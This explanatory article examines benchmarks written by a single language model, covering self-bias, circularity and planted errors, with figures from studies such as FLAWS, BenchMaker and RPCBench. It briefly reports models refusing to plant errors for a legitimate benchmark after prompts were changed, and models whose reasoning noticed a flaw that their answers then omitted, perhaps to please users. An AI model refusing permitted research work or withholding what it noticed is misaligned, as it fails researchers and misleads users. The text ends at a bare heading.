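# Benchmarks Written by a Single Language Model: How the Choice of Generator Affects Prompt Adherence and Validity

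## How one language model comes to write a whole benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. Each benchmark item pairs a question, passage, program or document with an answer key, which is the answer, label or error location that the benchmark counts as correct. People used to write these items themselves or collect them from exams, websites and code repositories. Now a language model often writes them, and often a single model, called the generator, writes them all. The models tested on the finished benchmark are called the evaluated models, and the generator may well be one of them.

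An early large-scale case is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic. It used language models to produce 154 datasets, because crowdworkers are slow and expensive and ready-made data does not always exist. The method ranged from telling a model to write yes/no questions to running several rounds of model writing and filtering, and human raters checked the results. Builders today give generators much harder tasks, such as writing working programs in twenty languages, long conversations, and documents with deliberate mistakes.

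### The jobs a model can do

Building and running a benchmark involves several jobs, and a model can take on any of them:

- writing the question, passage, program or conversation
- supplying the answer key
- planting an error, a deliberate mistake whose kind and place go into the answer key
- filtering, that is, discarding items that are too easy, ambiguous or wrong
- judging, that is, scoring the answers that evaluated models give

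A "sole generator" may therefore have done one of these things or all five, so readers can infer little from the label alone about how much of the benchmark depends on the model.

*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on body motion in video, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three roles. As the generator, Gemini only fills in fixed question templates. The right and wrong options both come from existing annotations under predefined rules, so Gemini never decides what counts as correct. It is also one of four "blind solvers" that try each question without the video, and a question is removed if Gemini and at least one other solver get it right. Gemini is then tested on the finished benchmark, after the filter has removed some of the questions it could guess.

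*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds its 3,920 programming problems from their solutions. DeepSeek-V3 starts from a real code snippet and writes a working solution with test inputs. A computer runs the solution and records the outputs, and then the model writes the matching problem. A smaller DeepSeek model attempts every problem ten times, and the problems it solves all ten times are removed. A third model, DeepSeek-R1, critiques the remaining problems. All three belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data or methods. Running the code guarantees that the recorded outputs match the solution, but not that the problem statement describes them properly. Human annotators accepted 87.6% of the problems they checked.

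At the far end is BenchMaker, a system by Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. It needs only a short description of what to test. One model writes the question, a line of reasoning and the answer, checks itself at each step, and starts again if it finds a mistake. The same model then answers its own question $T$ times. If the majority answer $\hat a$ differs from the recorded answer $a$, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one, which settles the answer key. Its attempts also set the item's difficulty label:

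$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_j \neq a]$$

The disagreement rate is the share of the generator's attempts at an item that disagree with the answer key. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it correlated at 0.415 with the error rates of real evaluated models, while the generator's own ratings of its items correlated at 0.089. But if the generator makes the same mistake when writing an item and when answering it, there is no disagreement, so this procedure misses the mistake. Yuan and colleagues used a separate model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to assess the quality of the finished items because a model tends to favour its own work.

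Planting errors also makes the answer key depend on the generator. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same source document and plants one flaw in one turn of the worse one. An evaluated model must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The instructions to GPT-5.5 set all three answers before it writes the text, so the key is wrong if GPT-5.5 puts the flaw in the wrong turn or accidentally adds a second one. The key's accuracy therefore depends on prompt adherence, the degree to which the generator's output meets every requirement in the item-writing instructions. GPT-5.5 also runs the checks meant to catch such errors, and it is one of the 21 evaluated models.

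### Why builders settle on one generator

The obvious reason to have one language model write a whole benchmark is money. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, each BenchMaker item costs about half a US cent and takes less than half a minute. When Yuan and colleagues tried the larger GPT-4o on mathematics items, it cost about sixteen times as much and raised label correctness from 0.922 to 0.931, on a scale where a human-written benchmark counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about five times as much as GPT-4o mini and reached 0.875.

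Builders use a model because its items are cheap, but price doesn't fully explain why they use only one. Splitting the items between two equally priced models costs no more per item. It does take more work, because builders must tune a second prompt and learn a second set of typical failures. The second model also has its own style, so if one model writes the chemistry questions and the other writes the history questions, a gap in scores between the subjects may reflect a difference between the models.

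Some benchmark builders choose a generator for its quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all 1,800 code-completion tasks in DevBench, a benchmark from Microsoft and Caltech researchers. Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues (2026) say in *DevBench* that they picked GPT-4o for its "fluency, reasoning, and code generation capabilities". They then tested GPT-4o and eight other models on the benchmark.

Other benchmarks end up with one generator because the alternatives can't follow the instructions. *InFi-Check* (2026) tests fact-checking with items that contain errors of specified kinds. For a second test set, it sought an open model to plant the errors, so that they would not resemble those of the GPT and Claude models behind the original data. In preliminary tests, two small open models, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, struggled to produce the required structured output, so DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion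 parameters, planted all the errors. These tests support the choice but don't measure how far apart the candidates were.

*RPCBench* (2026), which plants false premises in requests for recommendations, compared candidate generators on naturalness, diversity, controllability and use of evidence, and chose two instead of one: GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model reviewed the other's items. This review and the manual removal of duplicates cut the benchmark from 6,250 items to 4,623.

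Chou and colleagues give a different reason for using only DeepSeek models. They wanted to confine any bias to one model family. This makes sense if readers mainly care about the other families, but it also means accepting that the DeepSeek scores are the least trustworthy in the table.

### Validity and the circularity worry

Validity is how far a benchmark's scores support the conclusions people draw from them, such as which model is better at the task. Yuan and colleagues measure it by checking whether the answer keys are correct and whether the items test the intended skill. Both are necessary, but a benchmark that meets both could still favour one evaluated model, for instance because the questions use phrasing that this model handles well.

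A benchmark risks being circular if the model that writes it also takes it. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single system generates the questions, answers them and evaluates the answers. ERI guards against this by separating the roles, with GPT-5 Mini writing the questions, seven models from four providers answering them, and three models from three providers judging the answers. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) also assigns the crucial roles to different model families. It limits its model-based verifier to surface checks, such as relevance and ambiguity, so that the verifier's reasoning habits have less influence on which items are kept.

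ERI also defends its rankings with a more doubtful argument, that systematic errors in the reference answers hurt all evaluated models equally and so don't change their order. That would be true if every model were equally likely to disagree with a wrong reference answer. But a model that makes the same error as the generator gets credit for it, while a model that answers correctly loses the point. ERI checks for wrong reference answers by searching for items on which strong models score poorly, and this search flagged only 1.7% of items. It misses any wrong reference answer that the strong models also give.

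When a model is tested on questions it wrote, how much the overlap matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measures how far a model playing a persona shifts its answers on questions unrelated to that persona. GPT-5.5 wrote 94 of these questions and is one of the eight models tested, and it shifted least of the eight on the questions it wrote. The overlap has evidently not exaggerated GPT-5.5's shift, which is somewhat reassuring if the question is whether models shift at all. The overlap is more of a problem for deciding which model is steadiest, because GPT-5.5 may have shifted least either because it is steadier or because it benefited from having written the questions.

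The worry has some substance: in RankJudge, GPT-5.5 dropped from second place to seventh once another model wrote the items.

### Separating difficulty from self-bias

Self-bias is the amount by which a benchmark overstates the performance of the model that wrote it. It is easy to confuse with a difficulty effect, in which changing the generator makes the items harder or easier for all evaluated models alike. In an invented example that shows the difference, models A and B each write a set of items, and both models answer both sets.

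| | Items written by A | Items written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 80 | 60 |
| Score of model B | 70 | 60 |

Model A scores 80 on its own items and 60 on B's, while model B scores 70 on A's items and 60 on its own. B's items are harder for both models, so part of A's 20-point drop comes from difficulty rather than self-bias. Subtracting the gap between the models on B's items from the gap on A's items removes the difficulty effect and leaves (80 − 70) − (60 − 60) = 10 points.

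These 10 points are the sum of the two models' advantages on their own items. Let $a$ and $b$ be the advantages of A and B on their own items, and let $d$ be the extra difficulty of B's items. A's drop gives $a + d = 20$. B's advantage on its own items offsets part of their extra difficulty, so its drop gives $d - b = 10$. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $a + b = 10$. The table gives only two equations for three unknowns, so it doesn't determine how the 10 points divide between A and B.

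Whether A is really better than B depends on how the 10 points are divided, which the four numbers can't show. If all 10 belong to A, its lead on its own items is an artefact and the two models are equally good. If all 10 belong to B, A really is 10 points better, but that lead doesn't show on B's items.

Scores from a third model, C, which wrote neither set and is unrelated to both writers, can separate the extra difficulty of B's items, $d$, from each writer's advantage on its own items. If C scores 15 points lower on B's items than on A's, then $d$ is 15 and each writer has an advantage of 5. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty is the same for all three models. If B happened to write many questions on a subject where A is weak, A's weakness in that subject would look like self-bias.

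*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a larger table, reanalysing data in which five models choose between texts, some of them their own. It splits each result into how well a writer's text does with all the models, how readily a given model picks model-written text in general, and what remains when the writer and chooser are the same. The remainder averaged about 2 percentage points and could easily be chance, since 17 of the 120 possible ways of relabelling the models gave a remainder at least as large. The models' apparent preference for their own writing was mostly a shared taste for model-written text. This result concerns preferences between texts and doesn't carry over to test scores.

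Golnari and colleagues offer a weak defence of DevBench. They infer that GPT-4o's authorship had minimal effect because other models beat it. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, solved 84.8% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved 77.2%. But this comparison uses one column of the table, and it rules out only an advantage large enough to put GPT-4o first. If GPT-4o had gained 5 points from writing the tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet would still have won, and the true gap would be wider than the published one.

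Chou and colleagues looked more closely, following 3,600 problems through construction and recording five models' scores at each stage. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the problems, scored 47.1% on the unfiltered set, 25.7% after the easy problems were removed and 31.6% after the critic's pass, and fell from third place to fourth. They concluded that a bias towards DeepSeek models probably exists but is minimal. That seems fair for the filters, but these scores don't measure bias from the writing itself, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote even the unfiltered problems and there is no other author's set to compare them with.

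*MultivationBench* (2026) offers a partial check for bias towards the generator's own family without using a second generator. Models from that family scored 5.88 points higher overall than the rest, but they may simply be better models. Their lead was not unusually large on the one group of tasks that a model had written. This comparison is useful but indirect, because those tasks also differ from the others in what they require.

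In a cross-generator check, a second model writes all or part of the benchmark again, and the results are compared. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) did this on a small scale. Because Qwen-Plus wrote the whole benchmark and Qwen models are also tested on it, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 300 more items from 100 of the same source texts, using the same template.

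## What a planted error demands of the generator

Comparing two generators, as IndustrialKnowEval did, is of little use unless both followed the prompt. This matters most when the items have to contain mistakes. A clumsily worded question is usually still usable, but if a planted error turns out not to be an error, the answer key is wrong.

### What has to go right

Suppose a report says revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million, "an increase of 25%". A benchmark builder asks a generator to plant one calculation error in that sentence, and the generator changes 25% to 35%. This edit meets five requirements: the new figure is wrong, the mistake is a calculation error, the answer key identifies the right sentence, the wording doesn't give the error away, and the rest of the report is unchanged. The generator could have failed any of them.

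| Requirement | A possible failure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is really wrong | The generator writes "an increase of a quarter" | A model that correctly reports no error loses the point |
| The error is of the requested kind | It calls the revenue "profit", which is a terminology error | The result counts towards the wrong kind of error |
| It is the only error | It also gets the year of the report wrong | A model that reports the year gets a false alarm, or gets credit for an easier mistake |
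| It is at the recorded place | The answer key names the next paragraph | A model that finds the error loses the point |
| The text doesn't announce it | It adds "although the correct figure is 25%" | Models find the error without doing the sum |
| Everything else is unchanged | It rewrites the whole paragraph | Models can spot the passage by its style |

These failures bias scores in different directions. Planted errors that aren't really errors, or that are in the wrong location, make evaluated models look worse than they are, while giveaways make them look better. A stray extra error can do either, depending on whether models must locate the error or only detect one. So a planted-error score is not a safe lower limit on a model's ability.

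The requirements also conflict with each other. Suppose the report's summary repeats the 25% figure. If the generator changes only the later sentence, the report contradicts itself, and a model that flags the summary has found a real inconsistency but given the wrong location. If the generator changes both, the report contains two errors. To avoid either outcome, the generator has to track every other statement that depends on the one it changes, which gets harder as documents get longer.

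### How failed plants create a false weakness

Suppose the model being evaluated, the detector, finds 70% of real errors of kind A and 70% of kind B. The generator plants A successfully in 95% of items but B in only 60%. If the detector gets no credit on items where the planting failed, it scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% on A and 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% on B. The whole 24.5-point gap comes from the generator, although it makes the detector look much weaker on B, and even a perfect detector would score only 60% on B.

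Detectors do sometimes get credit on failed items, for instance when the test only asks whether an item contains an error and the detector raises a false alarm. Let $p$ be the share of items in which the planting succeeds, $d$ the detector's success rate on real errors, and $f$ the share of failed items on which it gets credit anyway. Its measured score is

$$m = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

When $f$ is zero for every detector, failed plants lower every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Otherwise the ranking can change. A second detector might find only 65% of real errors but flag 30% of the failed items. It scores 63.3% on A, behind the first detector's 66.5%. On B it scores 51% and beats the first detector's 42%, although it is worse at finding real errors of both kinds.

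A builder who knows $p$ can partly correct the measured score. With $f$ at zero, dividing 42% by 0.60 recovers the true 70%. But estimating $p$ means checking items by hand, and small samples give rough estimates. If 60 of 100 checked items contain the intended error, $p$ could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, which puts the detector's true detection rate between about 60% and 84%. Finding and removing the failed items is safer.

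### What format filters can catch

Generators differ a lot even in whether their output has the right format, which is the easiest thing to check. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark twice from the same 906 Panasonic technical documents, with the same prompts, document search and filters but different generators. One was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model that they ran on their own hardware, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each item was a multiple-choice question with five options and a list of correct letters, in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The filters removed items with faults such as options with a letter but no text.

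| | Qwen3-30B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Items generated | 23,910 | 26,395 |
| Items the filters removed | 10,353 (43%) | 143 (0.5%) |
| Items left | 13,557 | 26,252 |
| Cost | $3.20 | $330 |

The 43% slightly understates how often Qwen failed, because it excludes some output whose JSON was too faulty to count. The 5,334 seed questions, each used for five types of item, allowed for 26,670 items. About half of these survived with Qwen and 98% with Claude.

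Still, a surviving item from Claude cost about 53 times as much as one from Qwen. If bad format were the only problem, a builder could run Qwen for longer and discard more of its output, because a short program can recognise a letter with no text after it. But such a program can't check whether a planted error is really wrong. Bakhtiari and colleagues weren't planting errors, and their nearest equivalent was a type of item whose supplied documents must not help answer the question. The filters didn't test for that, and they removed a similar share of all five types.

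The items that passed the filters were not equivalent either. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before any extra training, scored 28.5% on the benchmark that Qwen3-30B wrote and 41.6% on Claude's. Claude's questions may be easier, or more of Qwen's answer keys may be wrong, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Asking a model to be wrong

One reason Bakhtiari and colleagues gave for choosing Qwen3-30B was its score of 84.7 on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following on which GPT-4o scores 83.9. But a good score on ordinary instructions is a poor guide to how a model handles a request for mistakes. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,012 English and Chinese instructions that go against what models usually learn, and the same Qwen model came last of 22 in English.

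Zhang and colleagues use the term "cognitive inertia" for a model's strong tendency to answer correctly even when the user wants something else. They trace it to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. The people who prepare these examples aim for correct, tidy and readable answers, and they rarely include a request for a deliberate mistake.

Two of their eight categories come close to error planting. In "Intentional Textual Flaws", the model must write text with specified defects, such as three sentences containing one, two and three typos respectively. In "Deliberately Incorrect Answers", it is given easy questions and must get only some right, for example five out of ten. The table shows English scores out of 100 for these two categories and, for comparison, for one that requires code without comments.

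| Model | Textual flaws | Wrong answers | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 88 | 79 | 83 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 84 | 90 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 31 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 47 | 57 | 76 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 14 | 14 | 76 |

Leaving comments out of code also goes against training, yet the models that struggle with deliberate mistakes do it fairly well, so a habit from training can't fully explain their difficulty. Writing exactly three typos or exactly five wrong answers also takes planning and counting, while leaving something out is simple. Thinking models, which work through a problem before answering, do much better on the two error categories, but this would follow from either explanation. *Inverse IFEval* didn't train the same model with and without examples of deliberate mistakes, which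 would be the direct test of its explanation.

The categories are small, with 43 English instructions for textual flaws and 93 for wrong answers, and some results look erratic. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0 on wrong answers in English and 26 in Chinese. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The scores can't be read as success rates for planting errors, because a request for one mistake requires less counting than these instructions do, but a builder usually also specifies the mistake's kind and place. The scores do show that models that perform similarly on ordinary instructions can perform very differently on these, so a builder should test candidate generators on planting errors.

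A model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly may still make errors that are too large or too small. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) needed incorrect answers as training data for *Knowingly Wrong*, which studies whether training a model on claims it disbelieves makes it misbehave more widely. One of their sources was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, then to rewrite its solution three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 or 2 meant a mostly correct solution, 3 or 4 a single wrong step, 5 or 6 a partial misunderstanding, and 9 or 10 nonsense.

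The results covered this whole scale, so "give a wrong answer" is too vague a prompt for planting a single error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could use the full range because they wanted to compare levels of wrongness, and they sorted the solutions into five groups. A benchmark builder could generate many solutions this way and keep only those with one wrong step. But the rating comes from another model, and arithmetic can be checked more strictly.

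### Checking for one slip by recalculation

Suppose an invented problem has the correct solution 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31, then 31 × 2 = 62. The builder's prompt asks for one arithmetic slip in the second step, with the wrong result carried through to the end. A good output is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 33, then 33 × 2 = 66. A program can recalculate each line and accept the item only if the second equation is the only false one and the final answer differs from 62.

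Each condition catches a different failure. After making the slip 36 − 5 = 33, a generator might return to the right answer by writing 33 × 2 = 62. The program rejects that item because it has two false equations. The generator might instead continue with the correct value and write 31 × 2 = 62. Only one equation is then false, but the program rejects the item because the final answer is right.

Recalculating each line doesn't catch errors of method. If the generator writes 36 + 5 = 41 and then 41 × 2 = 82, every equation is true, even though it should have subtracted the 5. To catch this, the program has to compare each line with the correct solution and look for a changed operation. The same comparison also reveals any other change in the wording.

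### One prompt for one bug

Computer programs allow similar checks, though builders don't always use them. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) started from TrickyBugs, a collection of faulty programs that people had written for programming contests, many with a corrected version. They gave the same prompt to GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI. Each model had to add exactly one new bug from a fixed list of kinds and preserve all existing bugs, without adding comments or changing the formatting. It also had to report the new bug's kind and character position in the file.

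This prompt covers nearly every requirement in the table above, and both models received it unchanged, so comparing their programs could show how the generators differ in adherence. But the validation script only checks that each program has valid syntax and compiles. Each model was given 3,043 faulty and 1,361 corrected programs, and the finished dataset contains exactly as many altered ones, so unless both models succeeded every time, their failures are still in the data. Granger and colleagues don't report either model's success rate, and they acknowledge that some items may be noisy. FLAWS, which the next section describes, also gave two models the same error-planting instructions.

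Two more checks would have been easy to add. The first is to run the test cases that come with the collection. A corrected program should pass them, so planting a bug in it should usually make at least one test fail. If every test still passes, the bug may be too subtle for the tests, or there may be no bug. The second is to have a program compare the file before and after the change and record where they differ, instead of trusting a model to count characters. This would also reveal any unrequested edits.

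These gaps affect what the dataset can show. In a small trial of 135 programs, a model repaired programs with only a planted bug more often than programs with both a human-written bug and a planted one. Granger and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of bug interact. But if planting fails in a program with no human-written bug, the program is still correct, and a "repair" that changes nothing passes every test. Failed plants would therefore raise the repair rate for programs counted as having only a planted bug. Programs with two bugs are also harder to repair simply because both need fixing.

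### Giving the generator a way out

*RPCBench* compared candidate generators on controllability, which is close to prompt adherence, across the different types of error, since a model can handle some types better than others. Its prompt also lets the generator abstain and explain why if the material doesn't allow a natural request with the assigned flaw. Without this option, the generator would have to write a request anyway, and the error would likely be weak or fake.

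Each item pairs a clean request with a corrupted one that differs by as few words as possible and contains exactly one flaw. The pairs make it possible to measure false alarms. Eleven models answered 400 pairs and criticised 0.55% of the clean requests, compared with 49.45% of the corrupted ones. So credit for indiscriminate suspicion, the $f$ in the formula above, is probably close to zero here. The roughly half of corrupted requests that the models didn't criticise are harder to interpret, because the models may have missed the flaw or there may have been no real flaw to find.

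This matters most for requests that lack necessary information. Across the full benchmark, models noticed the flaw in 10% of these, compared with 63% to 77% in the other three groups. In the clean version of one published example, the user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and specifies a limit of at least 500 pounds. The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and none for the other. The corrupted version replaces the 500-pound figure with only a requirement that the bench support the user and the plates.

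A sensible shop assistant might still recommend the only bench with a documented limit. A model that did the same would fail the item because, according to the answer key, nobody can now choose a bench without asking for a number. If many items are like this, the benchmark itself causes part of the models' apparent weakness.

For seven of the models, RPCBench also examined the reasoning that precedes the answer. On requests with missing information, the reasoning mentioned the flaw in about 41% of responses, but in nearly three-quarters of those the final answer didn't. This suggests that the 10% is only partly due to a failure to notice the flaw. The models may be too inclined to please the user, or may have treated the missing information as too minor to mention.

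### Running the code, and reading the documents

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, present DSDBench, which tests whether models can trace errors in data-analysis code. They asked GPT-4o to find the lines that use common data libraries and insert plausible mistakes that would crash the program. They also asked a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, to solve the tasks normally, and collected the mistakes it made. The weaker model doesn't have to follow any instructions about errors, so its training to be correct doesn't get in the way, but the researchers can't choose what kinds of mistake they get.

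Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of code through a tracing tool and discarded every program that finished without crashing. From the trace of each crash, they took the line that caused the error, the line where the program stopped and the error message. This deals with the most damaging failure, a planted error that isn't really an error, and most of the answer key no longer depends on the generator's own description of the error. People still had to correct some annotations, since 83% passed in one round of checking and 87% in the other.

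The check also showed that success in planting errors depends on the programs used. Errors planted in the easy and medium tasks of one source rarely caused a crash, so Yang and colleagues used only its hard tasks. A generator that looks unreliable on one set of programs might do well on another.

Programs with several errors are harder to verify. DSDBench builds them by combining errors that each crashed a separate copy of a program. But Python normally stops at the first crash, so running the combined program confirms only one of the errors. One error might also prevent another from having any effect.

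Most documents can't be run to test whether a planted error is real. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o plant 15 kinds of errors in Chinese financial documents, giving it short passages instead of whole files. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 documents and 4,123 errors. GPT-4o first reviewed the altered passages. For calculation errors, it had to write out the formula behind the figures, which lets anyone check the error by doing the arithmetic. Five financial experts then made the final check, with three of them reviewing each error.

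The experts' rules for deletion closely match the requirements. The experts removed a planted error if the sentence was actually correct, if a reader couldn't tell from the context that anything was wrong, or if the change introduced further errors. A wrong unit, for example, may also make two figures in the document disagree. Agreement among the experts was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rules also allowed at most four errors per document, but this limit evidently wasn't applied throughout, since the finished benchmark averages 4.2.

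Expert reviewers can remove bad errors but can't recover good ones that GPT-4o had already rejected. If GPT-4o kept the errors it could recognise, the benchmark would favour GPT-4o. It had the highest overall score of the models tested, 48.3 against 43.2 for Qwen3-14B. It also found 79% of the general-knowledge errors while Qwen3-14B found 50%, a gap that He and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o flagging too much. GPT-4o's lower precision supports their explanation, since only 39% of its reports in this category were correct, against 53% for Qwen3-14B. Both explanations could be true, and a benchmark with one generator can't separate them.

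Even after expert review, it can be unclear whether some kinds of planted error are errors at all. GPT-4o planted the ambiguous expressions in FinED-Bench but correctly identified none of them when later tested. One published example adds "except in special circumstances" to a rule against unreasonable conditions in contracts. An expert may see a serious defect there, but many real contracts contain such phrases. The low score may reflect how hard it is to agree on what counts as this kind of error.

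A generator's habits can also reveal its errors, even when the text doesn't explicitly point them out. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on passages from the same planting process that no human had verified, and its overall score rose from 43.2 to 53.9. The model may have become better at finding financial errors in general, or it may have learned what this process tends to produce. Testing it on naturally occurring errors would help distinguish these explanations.

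Using a program instead of a language model to plant errors doesn't remove giveaways either. A program plants the errors in MedPhysBench, so prompt adherence is not an issue, but a rule based only on length would still catch 38% of them. A score of 40% on such a benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that a detector understands the text.

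## Two models given the same error-planting instructions

Granger and colleagues gave two models the same bug-planting prompt but didn't report how often either one succeeded. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with scientific papers and counted the errors left after every step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 each planted errors in the same 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The shared prompts make this one of the better tests of how two generators differ in adherence, but the results are hard to interpret because each generator checked its own work in most steps.

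### Breaking a paper's claims

Each generator read a paper's LaTeX source and listed the paper's main claims. For each claim, it then planted one error that undermined the claim. The prompt required a conceptual mistake that the paper's authors might have made, that a master's student would miss on a casual reading, and that an expert could find from the text alone. It ruled out typos, misused citations and sentences that flatly contradict their neighbours. The generator had to return the exact original passage, the changed passage and an explanation of the error.

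One of the papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original, a bid doubles a reviewer's matching score for a paper, so a typical score goes from 0.26 to 0.52. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, raising the same score to 0.36. The new formula looks ordinary, but a bonus that small would rarely win colluders the papers they want, so the paper's finding that they obtained up to 30% of their targets no longer follows from its method.

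In early trials, models sometimes made superficial or stylistic mistakes, so Xi and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand a core conceptual flaw. Some models also cited their policies and refused to write false scientific content, even after further changes to the prompt. Xi and colleagues discarded the refusals without reporting how many there were or which generator they came from. Those figures would have been useful, because a refusal is the clearest failure to follow a prompt. Refusals can't have blocked many papers, because both generators produced at least one error for all 623.

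GPT-5 planted 9,154 errors, about 15 per paper, and Gemini planted 4,025, or six or seven per paper. Each generator planted one error per claim, and GPT-5 seems to have divided the papers into more claims, so its higher total doesn't mean it was better at planting errors. In a smaller repeat with 100 papers from other areas of computer science, the number of errors matched the number of claims exactly for both generators. So although the two models had the same instructions, they were often planting errors in different claims.

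### What each step removed

After planting, the errors went through five steps:

- The generator, in a fresh session, checks that the change introduces a real error, doesn't announce it, and doesn't just point out a weakness that the paper already had.
- The generator judges whether a language model reviewing the PDF would find the error more than about 20% of the time. If so, the error is too easy.
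- A program looks for the original passage in the paper's source and replaces it with the changed one. It drops the error if it finds no close match.
- The generator searches the altered paper, knowing that someone has broken a claim. Xi and colleagues discard every error it finds.
- Software turns the altered source into a PDF, which sometimes fails.

The table shows how many errors remained after each step, with the share of the previous row in brackets.

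| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 (99.6%) | 9,105 (99.5%) |
| After the "too easy" check | 3,373 (84%) | 1,722 (19%) |
| After text matching | 2,971 (88%) | 1,358 (79%) |
| After the generator's own search | 1,560 (53%) | 632 (47%) |
| After making the PDF | 1,287 (82%) | 468 (74%) |

Xi and colleagues then drew one error at random for each remaining paper. This left 448 papers with an error from Gemini and 265 with one from GPT-5, 713 items in all.

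### Strict filter or weak errors

By far the largest difference is at the "too easy" check, where GPT-5 kept 19% of its errors and Gemini kept 84%. GPT-5 may have planted weaker errors, or it may have been stricter about what counts as easy. Each generator judged only its own errors, so the counts fit both explanations equally well.

The breakdown by type of error doesn't explain the difference in survival rates. GPT-5 rejected 96% of the errors it had labelled as implementation errors, while Gemini rejected about 10% of its own. But the generators assigned these labels themselves, and GPT-5 used this one for 2,186 errors and Gemini for 200, so they may have applied it to different kinds of error. The smaller repeat gave nearly the same survival rates, 82% for Gemini and 17% for GPT-5, so the difference is stable. But the repeat had the same design, so it doesn't clarify the cause either.

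Running each model's filter on the other model's errors would have shown why the two kept such different shares. If GPT-5 had also kept only 19% of Gemini's errors, the difference would come from its stricter filter, whereas keeping 84% would mean that GPT-5's own errors were easier to spot. The swap would have taken about 13,000 more model calls, one for each error that passed the validity check.

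### Copying as a sign of adherence

The text-matching step is a cleaner comparison because the same program checks both generators. The prompt repeated, in capital letters, an instruction to copy the original passage character for character. The program looks first for an exact match and then for the closest one, accepting a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removed 12% of Gemini's remaining errors and 21% of GPT-5's, so GPT-5 badly misquoted the papers nearly twice as often.

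The two groups had already been through different "too easy" filters, so GPT-5's remaining errors might have been in passages that are harder to copy, such as ones full of formulas. The breakdown by section makes this less likely. The program removed 12% of Gemini's errors and 22% of GPT-5's in the methods sections, and almost the same percentages for experiments and results. GPT-5 also lost a larger share in five of the six error types. The exception was errors in reported results, where Gemini had only 13 errors at that point.

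GPT-5 probably copied less accurately, then. But copying is a small part of the task, and a model can misquote a passage and still have a good idea for an error. The last step, which removed 18% of Gemini's errors and 26% of GPT-5's, is harder to interpret. Xi and colleagues attribute the failures to problems such as missing files, which come from the papers rather than the generators, although GPT-5 may also have written more LaTeX that wouldn't compile.

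### Which errors people accepted

People checked whether the planted errors were real by examining one error from each generator in each of 59 papers. They accepted 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%). GPT-5 therefore did at least as well as Gemini on the most important requirement, even though it was worse at copying. The difference is too small to rank them, since two equally good generators would differ by this much about a quarter of the time.

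Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5, however, in a closer check of 29 of these papers by two annotators each. The annotators accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's. All six of Gemini's rejected errors must therefore be in the other 30 papers. Xi and colleagues picked the 29 papers at random, and a random pick had only about a 1 in 75 chance of avoiding all six. The checkers may have been stricter with one group of papers than with the other, which is another reason not to rely on the 90% and 97% figures.

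The rejected changes restated an assumption, reworded a simplification or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had. The validity check was meant to catch this kind of failure, yet it removed only 17 of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 49 of GPT-5's 9,154. A generator that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes, as with BenchMaker's self-checks.

The later steps make the problem worse. A failed plant can easily pass a filter that removes the errors the generator finds, because it contains no error to find. Suppose 5% of the 2,971 errors that Gemini searched for were not real errors, and all of them passed the filter. They would make up 9.5% of the 1,560 that were left, close to the share that people rejected. A builder who filters for difficulty should therefore check validity after filtering as well as before.

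### Which errors are harder to find

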